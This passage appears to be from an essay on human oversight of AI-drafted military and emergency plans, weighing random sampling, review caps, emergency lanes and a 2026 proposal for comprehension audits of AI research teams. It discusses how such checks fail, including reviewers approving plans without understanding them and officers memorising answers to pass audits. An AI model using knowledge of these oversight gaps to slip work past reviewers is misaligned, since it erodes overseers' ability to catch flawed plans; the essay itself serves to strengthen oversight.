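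Sampling suits plans that resemble each other and do limited harm if they fail. If one of the eight supply runs is flawed, two random checks have a 25% chance of finding it. If a software fault has spoiled four, the chance of finding at least one is 79%, and the staff can then hold back the whole batch. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to monitor the drafting tool but a poor way to approve a strike, because the officers would be approving most targets without checking them.

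### When waiting does more harm than a mistake

An enemy attack or a flood won't wait for a free reviewer. This is the most serious objection to a cap, and sometimes it should win. A check is worth the delay only if

flaw rate × catch rate × harm from a flawed plan > harm from waiting

Suppose the county's evacuation plan has a 10% chance of a flaw that would strand 200 people, and a two-hour check would find the flaw 86% of the time, early enough to fix it. On average, the check would save about 17 people from being stranded. The county should wait for it if the delay would leave five people behind, but send the buses now if it would leave 50, though a ten-minute call about the bridge may be better than either option.

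An emergency lane can handle such cases, but every section has a reason to call its plan urgent. In the Iran war, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence to avoid delaying the opening target lists. Naito suggests defining priority lanes by the formal type of case, so nobody has to judge the content. A headquarters could reserve its lane for rescuing casualties or responding to an attack, and exclude offensives whose start date it chose. An enemy who knew the limit could still create several emergencies at once, so the staff would need reserve reviewers who had practised the job.

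Caps also shut out good plans. Naito answers that an overloaded institution rations attention anyway, only less visibly, by signing off on some plans after a glance instead of a proper review. That is a good answer if the reviewers really are overloaded, but if they have time to spare, a cap rejects useful work without improving safety.

### Asking approvers to explain the work

A cap gives reviewers time, but they might not use it to understand what they approve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found signs of less thorough review in public AI software projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the median regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%. Human reviewers still looked at about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. But by June 2026 they wrote fewer than half as many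 comments per thousand lines on those changes, and even fewer on changes that showed AI use. Cleaner code could explain part of the fall. Still, a manager who tracked only whether each change had a reviewer would have seen almost no decline.

Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to test directly whether teams understand their own work. Independent auditors would work inside the company for months. They would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the team responsible. The team would then get short notice of a meeting, perhaps 90 minutes long, to explain what it built, why, and how it can fail. Team members could use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions.

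The team passes if, for every important aspect, at least one member can give an adequate answer. It fails if it has one critical gap or if its understanding is generally weak. The company must then pause any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its permission to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. The company should not discipline anyone for a failed audit, since that would encourage people to hide what they don't know.

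A fictional example shows why the auditors need follow-up questions. A team describes its testing software well and says it leaves unfinished runs out of its rankings. When an auditor asks to see where this happens, a team member finds that the software instead fills in the missing results with average scores. Nobody knows whether an unfinished run has ever ranked first, so the team fails. In a second example, an engineer can't justify excluding an odd result but understands the analysis and what remains unresolved. That team passes because the audit tests understanding, not scientific judgement.

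Auditors don't need to examine everything. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits.

No company appears to have tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit. A headquarters couldn't spare that much time for every order, but an experienced officer from another unit could spend half an hour each week questioning the approvers of one order. The Fort Polk officers, who had devised their own plan, would probably answer well, but the war-game player who defended the AI's plan probably would not.

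Officers could learn to pass the audits without challenging the plans they approve. Short notice and changing auditors make cramming harder, but after a few months officers would know the usual questions and could memorise a plan's reasoning. An officer could also understand a plan fully and not know that one of its facts is wrong. Planting errors in plans would test for that more directly.
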